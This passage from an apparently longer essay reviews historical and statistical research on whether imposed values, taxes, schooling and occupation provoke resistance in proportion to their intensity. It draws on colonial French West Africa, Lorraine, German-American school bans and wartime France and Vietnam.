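The amount and speed of imposition do not explain why some reactions were strong and others weak. Japan had the most change imposed on it, at the fastest pace, but saw the least violence. Interference with religion does not explain the difference either, since neither the sati ban nor the Shinto Directive led to a revolt.

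Reforms with local backing do better, provided the backers have authority over the matter. Hirohito could tell soldiers to lay down their arms and expect them to obey. Meru's elders had no such power over initiation, and the Shah's support for a policy made it less popular among his opponents. People's reactions also depended on what they expected to come next. Soldiers in northern India saw a cartridge as the start of forced conversion, and families at Mahiga connected a church rule with the surveyors marking out land. Japanese farmers who received land had less reason to fear the next decree.

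Organisation helps explain how large resistance became more than why it arose. The Bengal Army, the Kikuyu Central Association and Khomeini's followers each connected people who might otherwise have complained separately. The girls of Meru resisted with much less organisation, because each group could act in an afternoon.

These judgements rest on cases that are famous because of how they ended, and someone who knows the ending can easily explain it by pointing to a local ally who lacked authority or a fear that proved decisive. In Japan, total defeat, a cooperative emperor, land reform and a Soviet threat all came within a few years, so no one can tell from that case alone how much each contributed.

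The contrast between Thogoto and Mathira is the most informative because both communities had the same church and the same pledge, but they still differed in landholding, distance from Nairobi and recent quarrels with missionaries. Four countries, however well documented, are too few to show whether heavier imposition brings more resistance on average. That requires many more territories, including ones with little resistance.

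## Statistical comparisons across colonies and occupations

Researchers who want to know whether heavier imposition brings more resistance on average compare dozens of colonies at once. They record only a few countable facts about each, such as whether it had a railway or when its people first called for independence. This leaves out most of the detail in the Indian, Kenyan, Iranian and Japanese cases, but it gives colonies where little happened as much weight as those that revolted.

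### The first demand for independence

*Anticolonial Nationalism From Imagined Communities to Colonial Conflict* (Go and Watson, 2019) makes the widest such comparison, using a database of 124 colonised territories between 1700 and 1990. The database records the year in which people in each territory first publicly demanded independence. Each territory is counted once for every year it was a colony without such a demand, giving up to 12,032 territory-years. A regression then estimates what made the first demand more or less likely in a given year.

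The wait between colonisation and the first demand for independence ranged from decades to centuries. In French Morocco it was 32 years, from the protectorate of 1912 to the Independence Party's manifesto of 1944. Mexico's first formal declaration of independence, in 1813, came almost three centuries after the Spanish conquest. This range alone does not refute the proportionality claim. Even if every colony had the same small chance of a demand each year, some waits would be short and others very long by chance.

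The results for Asia and Africa are stronger evidence against the idea that more imposition simply produces more resistance. Economic transformation under colonial rule raised the chance of a demand for independence, but deeper social penetration, meaning settlers, missions, imported labour and redrawn borders, lowered it. A colony that received all four had, in any ordinary sense, more imposed on it than one that received none, yet its people tended to wait longer before asking for independence.

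Social penetration may delay a demand for independence by dividing the people who would have to make it. Imported workers and new borders put groups with little in common into the same colony, and mission converts may have more to lose from a break with the ruler. Alternatively, settlers and officials may have silenced people who wanted independence. The database cannot rule this out because it records only open demands.

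Go and Watson also measured when nationalism began, not how strong it became, and late demands for independence can still lead to fierce resistance. France invaded Algeria in 1830 and sent large numbers of settlers. Algerians fought the invasion for years, but the best-known early demand for an independent Algerian state came only in 1927, from Messali Hadj at an anti-imperialist congress in Brussels. The war that began in 1954 was one of the bloodiest of the period of decolonisation.

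The causes of first demands also changed over time. Between 1700 and 1878, when most of the demands came from the Americas, literacy and universities mattered, as Anderson's theory of print and schooling predicts. Between 1879 and 1990 railways mattered, and Go and Watson conclude that economic change and conflict among elites explain this later wave better than shared reading does. The railway result is hard to interpret, because railways open land to export crops and create winners and losers, but also carry newspapers, organisers and tax collectors. Data on features such as literacy and railways are missing for some territories and years, so some results use only part of the sample.

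### Equality first in the French empire

Comparing several empires mixes the effects of colonial policy with those of differences between the rulers. Lawrence avoided this by comparing territories within the French empire. In the first half of the twentieth century, many of the empire's subjects organised to demand political equality with French citizens. According to Lawrence, independence movements had replaced these campaigns for equality in most of the empire within twenty years.

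Lawrence argues that "exclusion produced nationalism" in the French empire. Calls for independence stayed muted where France granted political rights, as it did in Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana, Réunion, Polynesia, New Caledonia and parts of Senegal. Where France refused, reformers gave up on equality and began to ask for a separate state. Many historians had treated demands for equality as the first stage of nationalism, but Lawrence points out that if this were right, every equality movement should eventually have turned into an independence movement.

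Senegal provides the closest comparison. People born in four coastal municipalities, including Dakar, had a form of French citizenship that other Senegalese lacked. Lawrence examined what happened there when France extended equality and when it took equality away from the same people. New Caledonia fits her argument less well in the long run, since a strong independence movement grew among its indigenous Kanak people from the 1970s, long after they had become French citizens.

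In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18* (McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015), two political scientists questioned how much these cases can prove. Paul MacDonald noted that the territories France successfully absorbed were small and had been French for an unusually long time. Harris Mylonas raised the possibility that France granted equality where it already expected little nationalism. Lawrence replied that expectations of nationalist resistance did not influence French decisions, and that France did not limit its consideration of equality to people who were unlikely to turn nationalist. In her book, which MacDonald quotes, she attributed French policy more to ideology and political competition in France than to conditions in the colonies.

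Lawrence and MacDonald also disagreed about the reforms of 1946, which made people in Algeria, French West Africa and French Equatorial Africa citizens of a new French Union without giving them full equality. When leaders there asked for more, MacDonald took this as a sign that only full citizenship would ever have satisfied them. Lawrence answered that they were asking for more equality, not independence, and kept doing so as long as they were making progress. She accepted that their growing demands, such as those over wages and working conditions, made equality less attractive to French politicians.

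If she is right, republican equality was both the French value that spread most successfully and the one that did the empire the most harm. Colonial subjects took it seriously, much as Indian politicians had quoted Queen Victoria's proclamation back at her government, and they turned against France when it would not treat them as equals. A count of how much France imposed would miss this grievance, because it arose from the equality France withheld.

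### When French control broke down

Refusal gave people a reason to want independence, but most mobilised only when French control was already weak. In McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, MacDonald reports the book's finding that nine of the eleven French colonies that foreign forces occupied during the Second World War had nationalist outbreaks. None of the 21 colonies that stayed under French control did. If nine outbreaks had been distributed at random among these 32 colonies, the chance of all nine occurring in the occupied ones would be about one in 500,000.

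That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the colonies were not independent. Neighbours in Indochina had the same Japanese occupiers, and news crossed borders. But the comparison has an advantage over most others, because Japan, Britain and the United States chose where to send troops mainly for military reasons, and probably not because the people there were about to rebel. American troops landed in Morocco in November 1942, the same month French officials there reported such deep attachment to France.

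The invaders may have encouraged nationalism as well as weakening the French. Mylonas asked why Lawrence gave so little attention to foreign sponsors. In Vietnam, for example, Japan removed the French administration in March 1945 and had Emperor Bao Dai declare independence, months before Ho Chi Minh did so. In such a case it is difficult to separate the effects of French collapse from those of Japanese encouragement.

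Lawrence found a similar pattern over time within Morocco, using French archives to record nationalist events month by month from 1934 to 1956. These events were more common when imperial authority was disrupted, and at those times nationalists preferred large demonstrations to strikes, shop closures and meetings. In calmer periods they often gathered on religious or secular holidays, when there was an innocent reason for a crowd. This suggests that some nationalists wanted to protest all along and were waiting for a safer moment.

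Disruption came from political reform as well as war. In 1956 France began to hand power to elected assemblies in its African territories. Politics then moved from Paris to the individual territories, and talk of independence increased, although France was imposing less than before.

India looks like a counterexample, since Britain kept control throughout the war and still faced mass nationalism afterwards. Lawrence answers that Indian nationalism was well established before 1939, and that existing movements can survive without a breakdown in control. This is plausible, but it means her argument applies best to the start of mass protest. Her argument also does not explain when empires end. France regained control of Algeria and Madagascar after nationalist outbreaks, and only Syria and Lebanon became independent as the war closed.

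Lawrence found no clear relationship between how urban a French colony was and whether it had nationalist protests. Go and Watson's result for economic change seems to conflict with this. Both findings can be true, because a few lawyers can make a first demand for independence, while mass protests require an opportunity that towns and railways do not create by themselves.

### Soldiers and taxes in French West Africa

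Quiet years are hard to interpret without knowing whether people were obeying. In *Enforcing Colonial Rule*, Cogneau and Mo (2024) directly measured obedience to military conscription and the head tax, a flat sum that nearly every adult and teenager owed, in six colonies of French West Africa from 1919 to 1949. Both policies reached far more people than French schools or law courts did, though neither required anyone to adopt a French belief.

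Officials set each district an annual conscription target, which averaged about 146 men. Districts recruited 99.4% of their targets on average and rarely missed them by much. Yet young Africans were far from willing to serve. About 19% of the men on the lists did not turn up, and some of them had left for British colonies. Drafting boards accepted only 23% of the rest as fit, and a lottery took about a third of the fit men who had not volunteered. The army succeeded because it asked for few men, seldom more than a tenth of a district's 20-year-olds.

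Compliance with the head tax was also high. In the average district, officials collected about 85% of what they would have raised if everyone liable had paid. By colony, the share ranged from about two thirds in Dahomey (now Benin) to more than 90% in Guinea, Ivory Coast and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso). The exact percentages are uncertain because colonial population counts were crude, and Cogneau and Mo had to estimate how many people were liable. The tax averaged 16 francs at 1937 prices, or about nine days' income for an ordinary adult.

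The tax evidence supports the proportionality claim better than anything else in these comparisons. Cogneau and Mo took records of tax protests from colonial governors' political reports. Only about 8% of districts had a tax protest in a typical year. A 10% increase in the tax raised the chance that a new protest would begin by about one percentage point. If that estimate holds for larger increases, doubling the tax would raise the chance by about seven points, nearly doubling it. Tax increases did not reliably predict conflicts about other matters, so they were probably not just a sign of general trouble.

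This near-proportional result should be read with some caution. The conflict records cover only years ending in 3, 6 or 9, and governors may have left out protests that embarrassed them. The estimate also becomes statistically uncertain when Cogneau and Mo compare only districts in the same colony and year, but is clear again when they exclude districts with any earlier conflict. Most importantly, the result concerns tax increases, so a district that had paid a high tax for years could be calmer than one where a low tax had just gone up.

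Higher conscription targets, by contrast, did not lead to more protests or more absentees. One likely reason is that a larger draft still took only a few men, each of whom could try to run away, whereas a tax increase hit every family at once and gave neighbours a shared complaint and an obvious person to take it to.

Officials knew that tax increases were dangerous. They raised rates more slowly where rates were already high. In 1933, during the Great Depression, more than a fifth of districts reported tax protests, and the government largely stopped raising the tax until after 1935. It showed much less concern for suffering that did not lead to protest. Districts hit by a severe drought in 1937–38 got no tax relief, and neither did districts where the price of export crops had collapsed. Some of the obedience that Cogneau and Mo measured therefore resulted from the government's restraint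 in raising the tax.

Their data also begin after the worst fighting. In 1915 and 1916, people in parts of French Sudan (now Mali), Upper Volta and Dahomey revolted against France's heavy recruitment of soldiers for the war in Europe. France defeated them and, after the war, introduced the more predictable lottery. The calm that followed is as hard to explain as the later quiet of Roman provinces that had once fought the census.

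### Communities the British left alone

Lange (2025), in *Nation-States, British Colonial Pluralism, and Nationalist Civil War*, studied Zomia, the hill country of mainland Southeast Asia and nearby parts of India, Bangladesh and China. Indirect rule there seems to have contributed to conflict with later governments, though it should provoke less resistance than direct rule if people mainly resent interference. Between 1946 and 2020, communities in Zomia fought 23 civil wars for self-rule, 22 of them in former British colonies.

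About two thirds of these wars involved peoples whom the British had ruled indirectly, such as the Naga of north-eastern India. Britain gave many hill peoples their own local institutions, kept them out of colonial legislatures and barred outsiders from entering their areas without a permit. Officials said this protected small communities from their lowland neighbours, but it also kept anticolonial politics out of the hills. When India, Burma and later Bangladesh tried to absorb these areas, the communities were used to governing themselves and could organise through their local institutions. Reactance theory also predicts that people used to governing themselves will resist losing that freedom.

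Lange's case is persuasive for the Naga, but the count of 22 out of 23 is weaker evidence than it seems. He chose Zomia because it has more of these wars per country than anywhere else. India, Bangladesh and, until 1937, Burma were also part of a single British colony, so something specific to British India could explain most of the pattern.

### Foreign occupation and suicide attacks

In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), the political scientist Robert Pape examined 188 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001 and concluded that most belonged to organised campaigns to force democracies out of territory the attackers considered their homeland. His book *Dying to Win* (2005) extended the list to 315 attacks and argued that such campaigns are especially likely when occupier and occupied have different religions, because the difference makes people fear that the occupier will change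 their whole way of life. The attackers need not be devout. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, who carried out more of the attacks than any other group, were secular separatists from a mostly Hindu minority fighting a mostly Buddhist state.

Scott Ashworth, Joshua Clinton, Adam Meirowitz and Kristopher Ramsay objected in 2008 that Pape's 2003 article examined only places where suicide attacks took place. Such a sample can show how often attackers faced an occupation, but not how often occupations lead to attacks. Suppose there are 200 conflicts and 20 suicide campaigns, 18 of them against occupiers. Occupation could have a huge effect or none, depending on how many of the 200 conflicts involve an occupation.

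| Invented world | Conflicts with an occupier | Of these, with suicide campaigns | Other conflicts | Of these, with suicide campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation is common | 180 | 18 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Occupation is rare | 20 | 18 (90%) | 180 | 2 (1%) |

Pape replied that his book had also looked at occupations by democracies that led to no suicide campaign. This answers part of the objection, because comparing occupations can show whether a religious divide matters. Showing whether occupation itself matters requires comparing occupied places with places that had no occupier.

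In *Do Foreign Occupations Cause Suicide Attacks?* (2014), Simon Collard-Wexler, Costantino Pischedda and Michael Smith made a better comparison, between insurgencies against foreign occupiers and other insurgencies. They found that suicide attacks were more likely against occupiers, which supports Pape's main claim. Because they studied only insurgencies, their results show which rebels turn to suicide attacks but not whether occupation causes people to rebel.

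The findings also depend heavily on what counts as an occupation. Pape included Sri Lanka's rule over Tamil areas, which other governments recognised as Sri Lankan territory. The role of religious difference is also uncertain. The Kurdistan Workers' Party used suicide attacks against Turkey in the 1990s, although most Kurds and Turks are Sunni Muslims. Eli Berman and David Laitin have argued that rebels choose suicide attacks when their targets are too well defended for ordinary methods, as foreign armies usually are.

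This research mostly treats occupation as present or absent, which is its main weakness as evidence for the proportionality claim. It does not show whether 100,000 troops provoke more attacks than 10,000, or whether an occupier who rewrites the school curriculum faces more attacks than one who only guards the roads. The number of attacks is also a poor guide to how many people reject the occupier's values, because a handful of people can carry out a suicide campaign.

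### Amount, kind and timing

The amount of imposition matters in these comparisons, but resistance rose roughly in step with it only in the case of the head tax. This may be because the tax was a single burden that officials could raise by a known sum, everyone in a district paid it, and they all learned of the increase at about the same time. Few attempts to spread a value have these features. A mission or a new border affects people unequally and can turn them against one another, which may be why Go and Watson found that social penetration delayed demands for independence.

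Adding up schools, taxes, settlers and soldiers into one total would therefore be a poor way to predict revolt. The effects of a railway and a mission station might cancel out in the total even if each was strong. The total would also leave out the refusal of equal rights, which Lawrence's evidence suggests did more to create nationalists in the French empire than any particular French custom.

Timing is the greatest difficulty for the claim of proportionality. The wartime outbreaks in the French colonies came when the empire was least able to impose anything. A defender of the claim could reply that anger had built up over decades in proportion to French interference, and that the invasions merely released it. The 21 uninvaded colonies stayed quiet, but that does not rule this out, because people there may have been just as angry. A fair test would be to check whether the invaded colonies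 with the longest and most intrusive French rule had the largest outbreaks. But eleven colonies, two of which had no outbreak, are too few to tell.

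## Natural experiments on forced assimilation and repression

The main weakness of these comparisons is that rulers chose where to impose their values and how hard, and adding more colonies would not fix that. Natural experiments avoid this problem by using differences created by a law, a border or even a rounding rule. Most known cases concern minorities inside a state or people under wartime occupation, and researchers have studied nearly all of them with one of two designs.

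### The ban on German in Midwestern schools

Before the First World War, Cincinnati and Indianapolis had public schools that taught in German for half the day, and German-speaking congregations ran many schools of their own. After the United States entered the war in 1917, people threatened to tar and feather German-Americans who would not buy war bonds, and a mob in Illinois hanged a German immigrant, Robert Prager. In 1919 Indiana and Ohio barred German from elementary schools, including church schools, while neighboring Michigan and Kentucky did not. The Supreme Court ended such bans in private schools in 1923.

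Fouka (2020) studied how the bans affected the sons of German immigrants. Comparing Ohio with Michigan would mix the effect of the ban with every other difference between the two states, and comparing younger with older men in Ohio would mix it with everything else that changed between generations. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. The researcher measures the gap between the states among men who had left school before 1919, then the gap among men who were still of school age, and subtracts the first from the second. The result is the effect of the ban, as long as the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

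The 2016 version of the study, the source of the figures used here, compares rates of volunteering for the US Army in the Second World War. Among the older men, the rates in the two groups of states differed by about 2 percentage points. Among the younger men, the rate was 9.6 points lower in the states where German had been illegal. Fouka attributes about 7 points of that gap to the ban, which is a very large effect given that only 13% of the younger men volunteered.

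The men who had been at school under the ban also gave their children more German names. The average shift was comparable to calling a son Fritz or Kurt instead of Andrew. They were also 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry other German-Americans, but this result is less reliable than the other two because it depends on Fouka's adjustment for how many German-Americans lived in each state. In the simplest comparison, without that adjustment, the ban seemed to make them marry outsiders more often. The adjustment is reasonable, since a man's marriage depends on whom he can meet as well as on whom he prefers.

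Several checks support the general picture. The names that older men chose show no sign that the states were already diverging before the ban. The ban had no clear effect on volunteering among the sons of Italian immigrants, who had no comparable network of schools to lose. The effect on names was also largest for men born between 1907 and 1912, who spent the most time in school under the ban. Such evidence on how the effect varies with exposure is unusual, and it favours the weak version of the proportionality claim.

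However, the study covers only four states, and its results would be misleading if hostility to Germans had been worse in Indiana and Ohio in a way that affected children more than adults. Fouka replies that the campaign against German was just as strong in Michigan, and that the outcome in each state often depended on the character of its education officials.

### What German-American families did instead

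In the Bisin-Verdier model, parents make up at home for what the school stops teaching. Fouka found a sign of this in church records. The number of Sunday-school pupils rose after the ban among Lutherans, who valued German as the language of their faith. Fouka and Reich (2024), in *Nation Building and AI*, treat this as evidence that parents put more into their children's cultural identity. The reaction in naming was also stronger in counties with more Lutherans. It disappeared among men with a German father and a non-German mother, who if anything chose names that were slightly less German, although they too volunteered less.

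Sunday schools are community institutions, so the records show what congregations and parents did together but not how much anyone taught at home. They also don't show what families were reacting to. According to *Language loyalty in the German-American Church*, a study of the churches' internal documents, most pupils in these schools may have spoken English better than German from the early 1880s. If so, many of the children affected in 1919 would have lost little practical instruction. The insult to their parents may have mattered more than the lost lessons, in which case the ban had its effect by making families value being German more.

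German immigrants also responded to hostility by leaving, which a count of protests in the places they left would miss. Ferrara and Fishback (2020) followed almost 150,000 German-born men between the 1910 and 1920 censuses and found that those who left hostile counties moved 585 miles on average. They often ended up in worse jobs and were less willing to become American citizens.

*Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?* (Lleras-Muney and Shertzer 2015) seems at first to contradict all this. Many states required schools to teach in English without singling out German, and the share of pupils living under such laws rose from about 15% in 1910 to 47% in 1920. The paper compared immigrant children across the country and found that the laws slightly raised literacy among those who lived in central cities or whose parents spoke no English. The laws had no effect on later wages, citizenship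 or Army service. Raising the age at which children could take a job did far more for them. According to a summary by SIOE, a society of researchers on institutions, these children were becoming American quickly in any case.

The two results are compatible. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer averaged over Italians, Poles, Jews and many others, most of whom had no reason to see an English-only law as an attack on them in particular. Their measure of Army service also includes conscripts, while Fouka's includes only volunteers. Together, the studies suggest that a general rule about the language of schooling changed little, and that a law naming one group's language made some of that group cling to it. Nobody has good records of how strictly officials enforced either kind of law.

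### Lorraine on both sides of the 1871 border

The German-American ban lasted four years, while Germany and France alternately tried to assimilate the people of eastern Lorraine over eight decades. Germany took this part of the French region after the war of 1870–71, France recovered it in 1918, Germany seized it again in 1940, and France was still trying to reassimilate its people in the early 1950s. Western Lorraine stayed French except under wartime occupation.

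Dehdari and Gehring (2022), in *The origins of common identity*, compared the two sides with a regression discontinuity, a design that looks for a sudden jump at a cut-off. Before the division, villages three kilometres either side of the 1871 line had similar soil, roads and railways. Attitudes might change gradually with distance from Germany, but there is no obvious reason for them to jump at a line that no longer divides countries, so a jump there would measure the effect of having been on the eastern side.

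The comparison is fair only if the negotiators did not draw the border around people who were already different. Chancellor Bismarck wanted to take only German-speaking areas, but General Moltke insisted on keeping the French-speaking fortress city of Metz, which his troops had captured, and the emperor agreed. France kept more land in the south by letting the German army hold a victory parade on the Champs-Élysées. Dehdari and Gehring found no consistent jumps at the border in twelve features of geography and economic life before 1871. A historian's scores for regional feeling in the grievance lists of 1789 have the same average on both sides, but there are only 19 scores.

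Dehdari and Gehring's main outcome is the vote in a 1969 referendum on President de Gaulle's proposal to give the regions more power. The proposal failed nationally, but in Lorraine the average municipality voted 59% in favour. Among municipalities within ten kilometres of the old border, support was 12.6 points higher on the formerly German side. With a wider band of about 36 kilometres the gap was 9.8 points, and it was still 9.1 when they left out every German-speaking municipality. In surveys around 2000, people on the formerly German side felt closer to their region than people on the other side did, and equally close to France.

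Two of the later outcomes are less convincing than the 1969 vote and the surveys. The eastern side gave 6 to 7 points more support to the European treaties put to French voters in 1992 and 2005, which Dehdari and Gehring read as support for a Europe of regions. But families whose grandparents had changed nationality several times might also favour European integration because they feared another war. The subscription rate for a regional newspaper, *Le Républicain Lorrain*, was 11 points higher in the east, but the paper is published in Metz, on the eastern side, and Nancy in the west has its own regional daily.

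### How Lorraine's regionalists organised

German officials restricted the press in the annexed territory, controlled its schools and allowed arbitrary house searches. Its inhabitants had fewer political rights than other Germans. They at first welcomed the return of French rule, but some historians think French policy after 1918 was even harsher. A commission sorted residents by how French they were and limited the travel of those with a low grade. One resident said that "instead of making us love France, it did just the opposite". The government also made French the only language of instruction, replaced local teachers and officials with outsiders, and banned three autonomist papers in 1927 and 1928.

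Many people in the annexed territory responded by founding parties, associations and newspapers, in both French and German. No regionalist had sat in parliament for any part of Lorraine before 1871, and none did for the western part afterwards. In the east, regionalists won roughly half the seats or more under Germany, and between 50% and 80% under France until the Second World War. These figures fit the proportionality claim if French rule was harsher, but the comparison is rough because the elections were to different parliaments under different rules. The resistance also led to some restraint. In 1924 Prime Minister Édouard Herriot announced that French law would apply in full, but he backed down on religion, and the state still pays the clergy in Alsace and eastern Lorraine.

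Dehdari and Gehring propose that regional organisations kept the identity alive after the repression ended, because people who have learned to run a party or a newspaper can do so again more easily. The early organisations appeared only where there was repression, which supports this explanation. The link to the present is weaker, because most of the parties and newspapers disappeared after real or alleged ties to Nazi Germany discredited them, so few of today's organisations descend from them. People in the east may instead favour regional power to protect their special legal arrangements, though Dehdari and Gehring answer that these now cover only a few subjects, such as some welfare payments.

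Because eastern Lorraine experienced two annexations, foreign schoolteachers, censorship, purges and a harsher war together, the design can show that this history as a whole strengthened regional identity, but not which part did so or whether the effect was proportional to how severe the treatment was. It also shows that people can react against a government they do not regard as foreign. Residents turned to regional parties under France as they had under Germany, while remaining as attached to France as their neighbours.

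### Does it help to let locals govern?

Germany's occupation of France in 1940 offers a test of indirect rule. German officers governed the north and the Atlantic coast, and left the south to a French government at Vichy, which collaborated with them. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, compared municipalities near the line between the two zones. They considered the line's location arbitrary at the local level, and found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side.

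Their explanation is that Vichy gave some French groups a share of power and excluded others. Groups that gained authority were less likely to resist, and violence was greater where the excluded groups were strong. Since Vichy was a right-wing government, the excluded were mainly on the left. If this is correct, nationalism explains less of the French Resistance than is commonly thought, because a patriot should have opposed the occupation whichever party controlled local government.

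Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, objected that the demarcation line was not arbitrary. Germany needed double-track railways to move troops across France, and its negotiators placed the line partly to keep those railways in their own zone. The Resistance, working with the Allies, attacked railways, so the German zone might have had more sabotage only because it had more targets. To test this, they compared sabotage and armed attacks in municipalities with and without double-track lines inside the same zone. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary in *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, they concluded that the railways, not the form of government, explain why the German zone had more violence.

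Ferwerda and Miller responded in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*. The argument depends on whether the line was arbitrary in the places they compared, even if German planners considered railways when they drew it on a national map. Chemins de mémoire's *La ligne de démarcation*, a French government history page, reports that the occupiers regularly altered the route locally, which at least shows that they cared about the details. The comparison is also complicated because German troops moved into the Vichy zone in November 1942, before most of the armed resistance. From then on, the two sides differed more in which officials governed people than in whether people saw German soldiers.

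The railway objection is serious enough that Ferwerda and Miller's main result does not prove that devolved rule calms a country. Their finding about excluded groups is harder to explain with railways, and it resembles what happened in the French empire, where people denied political rights turned to nationalism. A broader lesson of *Lines of Demarcation* is that a natural experiment is only as trustworthy as the history of how its line was drawn. That lesson applies to Lorraine too, because historians have debated how much its iron ore mattered to the German negotiators.

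### Bombing, the Marines and the Nazi annexations

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, describes an unusually clean natural experiment from the American war in Vietnam. American officers answered a long questionnaire about security in each South Vietnamese hamlet, and a computer program turned the answers into a score, which it rounded to a letter grade. Planners used the grades when choosing where to bomb. Because of the rounding, two hamlets with almost the same score could get different grades, and the one with the worse grade was more likely to be bombed.

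Bombing strengthened the communist insurgency. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a hamlet had an active guerrilla squad by about 27 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 38%. Bombing also weakened local government and made villagers less likely to take part in non-communist civic groups.

The bombing did not silence people, although the inverted U predicts that force this severe would. One likely reason is that the bombs fell on the loyal and the disloyal alike. Fear keeps people from joining rebels only if staying at home is safer, and for these villagers it may not have been. The theory would have predicted the result better if it had accounted for how well a government targets its punishments as well as how harsh they are.

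Dell and Querubin's second comparison used the boundary between two military regions. North of it, the US Marines placed small teams in villages to work alongside local militias, while south of it the Army relied on overwhelming firepower. Near the boundary, insurgents attacked more often on the Army's side, and people there thought worse of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Dell and Querubin are more cautious about this result because the Marines and the Army differed in more than their tactics. Both comparisons concern how a war was fought more than the spread of values, although one American aim in the war was to win people over to a non-communist political order.

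In *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation*, Mario Cannella, Alexey Makarin and Ricardo Pique find that direct German rule in north-eastern Italy caused a political backlash that continued after the war. Germany occupied the north and centre of the country after Italy changed sides in September 1943. It left most of this area to Mussolini's puppet republic but ran two border zones itself, in effect annexing them. The researchers compare municipalities near the edge of these zones and find that the Communist Party did better after the war where German control had been direct. The Communists had been prominent in the armed resistance, so a vote for them may have expressed hostility to the former occupiers. But the Communist vote is a poor measure of Italian nationalism, and people who had suffered more under the occupation might have wanted radical economic change for other reasons.

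### Schooling that changed identities

Imposed schooling has often worked. In the early nineteenth century, millions of people in France spoke Breton, Occitan, Basque or other regional languages. The Guizot law of 1833 required municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants to maintain a primary school. Guillaume Blanc and Masahiro Kubo compared municipalities just above and just below that threshold. According to Fouka and Reich, Blanc and Kubo found that the schools did much to replace regional languages with French, and that effects on national identity lasted into the second half of the twentieth century.

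Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella (2013) found that Catalan schooling had a similar effect in the other direction. Catalonia's schools taught only in Spanish under Franco's dictatorship, but in 1983 the regional government introduced teaching in Catalan. Pupils who had more years of it later felt more Catalan and were more likely to vote for Catalanist parties. This was true even of those whose parents came from elsewhere in Spain, and the parents do not seem to have undone the school's influence at home.

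In Turkey and Prussian Poland, schooling strengthened the identities it was meant to weaken. The new Turkish republic closed religious schools in 1924 and put all education under a secular ministry. Seyhun Orcan Sakalli found that children of religious parents who grew up under the reform developed stronger religious identities. In Prussia's Polish provinces, the government made German the main language of instruction in the early 1870s and took over appointing teachers in 1886. Fouka counts a 2018 study of this policy's effect by Francesco Cinnirella and Ruth Schüler among the cases of backlash. In 1901, pupils at Września refused to answer in German in their religion lessons, and teachers beat them. Tens of thousands of children joined a school strike in 1906 and 1907.

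China's attempts to teach political values in schools succeeded on the mainland but failed in Hong Kong. Davide Cantoni and colleagues found that students taught from a politically revised curriculum, which reached the mainland's provinces between 2004 and 2010, trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. In 2012 the Hong Kong government proposed a course in "Moral and National Education", and protesters who called it indoctrination got it shelved. People in Hong Kong had a stronger identity of their own but also more freedom to protest, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The students surveyed on the mainland also all attended Peking University, so they were probably better than most at learning what they were taught.

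### Attainable goals, high returns, strict enforcement

The table compares these cases with Fouka's three conditions for building a nation through schools. Several entries are judgements that historians could dispute.

| Case | Distance from families' own identity | Rewards for conforming | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France after 1833 | Moderate; another language but usually the same religion | High; French opened state jobs | Close supervision of teachers; attendance optional until 1882 | Spread of French and of national identity |
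| Catalonia after 1983 | Small for Catalan families, larger for migrants' children | High | Throughout the school system | Stronger Catalan identity |
| Indiana and Ohio, 1919–23 | Small by most accounts | High | Unknown | Backlash, mostly where German identity was strong |
| Eastern Lorraine, 1871–1953 | Moderate | Mixed; outsiders took many official posts | Strict | Stronger regional identity |
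| Turkey after 1924 | Large for religious families | High for those who took state jobs | Strict | Backlash among children of religious parents |
| Prussian Poland, 1870s–1914 | Large in language and religion | Low; Poles seldom reached senior posts | Strict; beatings and fines | Backlash |

Strict enforcement had the worst results in these cases. Prussia punished children and their parents and still faced a mass strike, and eastern Lorraine went through decades of repression. France succeeded at a time when parents could keep their children at home. Fouka and Reich point to Blanc and Kubo's finding that French schools had more effect where local notables supervised teachers and where more of the clergy had sworn loyalty to the secular state. This is a kind of enforcement, but it was directed at teachers. The condition might hold for supervising teachers but not for punishing families, and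 its wording doesn't distinguish between them.

There is better evidence that rewards matter. Blanc and Kubo found larger effects where more parents chose to send children to school and where steam engines had spread faster, both signs that education paid. In modern Germany, Christina Felfe and colleagues studied a reform that gave some immigrants' children citizenship at birth, and found that those who benefited showed more trust and cooperation at school. The state offered citizenship and demanded very little in return. The German-American case fits this explanation less well, because English and an American identity certainly paid in Ohio in 1919. Fouka found weak evidence that, among sons of two German parents, those who were at school under the ban later earned less, so some may have kept their German identity even though it lowered their earnings.

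The same case is also evidence against the simple form of attainability. Germans were reputed to assimilate more readily than other immigrants, and Fouka chose them partly because the policy should have worked on them if it worked on anyone. Among Germans, however, the reaction was stronger where attachment to German was already stronger, just as the reaction in Turkey was stronger among religious families. The strength of a family's existing identity predicts backlash better than the distance between its culture and the majority's. The two are easy to confuse because distant cultures are often also strongly held.

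Fouka drew up the conditions after reading several of these studies, so the cases are not an independent test of them. With three conditions and only six cases, almost any pattern could be made to fit. *The Economics of Nation-Building*, a review by Rohner and Zhuravskaya (2024), considers other preconditions that could replace some of the three, including how polarised and segregated a country's language groups are.

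### From minorities to foreign hegemons

A German-American boy in Ohio met English-speaking Americans every day, expected to work for them, and could not make them leave the country. A foreign hegemon rarely has these advantages. In most colonies the rulers were few, schools reached a minority of children, and the best jobs were closed even to people who conformed. French West Africa therefore lacked most of the conditions that helped France turn Bretons into Frenchmen, so we should expect imposed schooling to convert fewer people there.

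Resistance to a hegemon would also take a different form. Lorrainers under France asked for autonomy and German-Americans gave their children German names, partly because neither group could realistically expect its own state, whereas people in a colony could. The studies of minorities measure attachment to an identity and those of Vietnam and wartime France measure violence, but none follows the same people from attachment to violence. A hegemon that provoked as much feeling as Ohio did might find a few more parents choosing traditional names, or it might face a war if there were already a movement to join.

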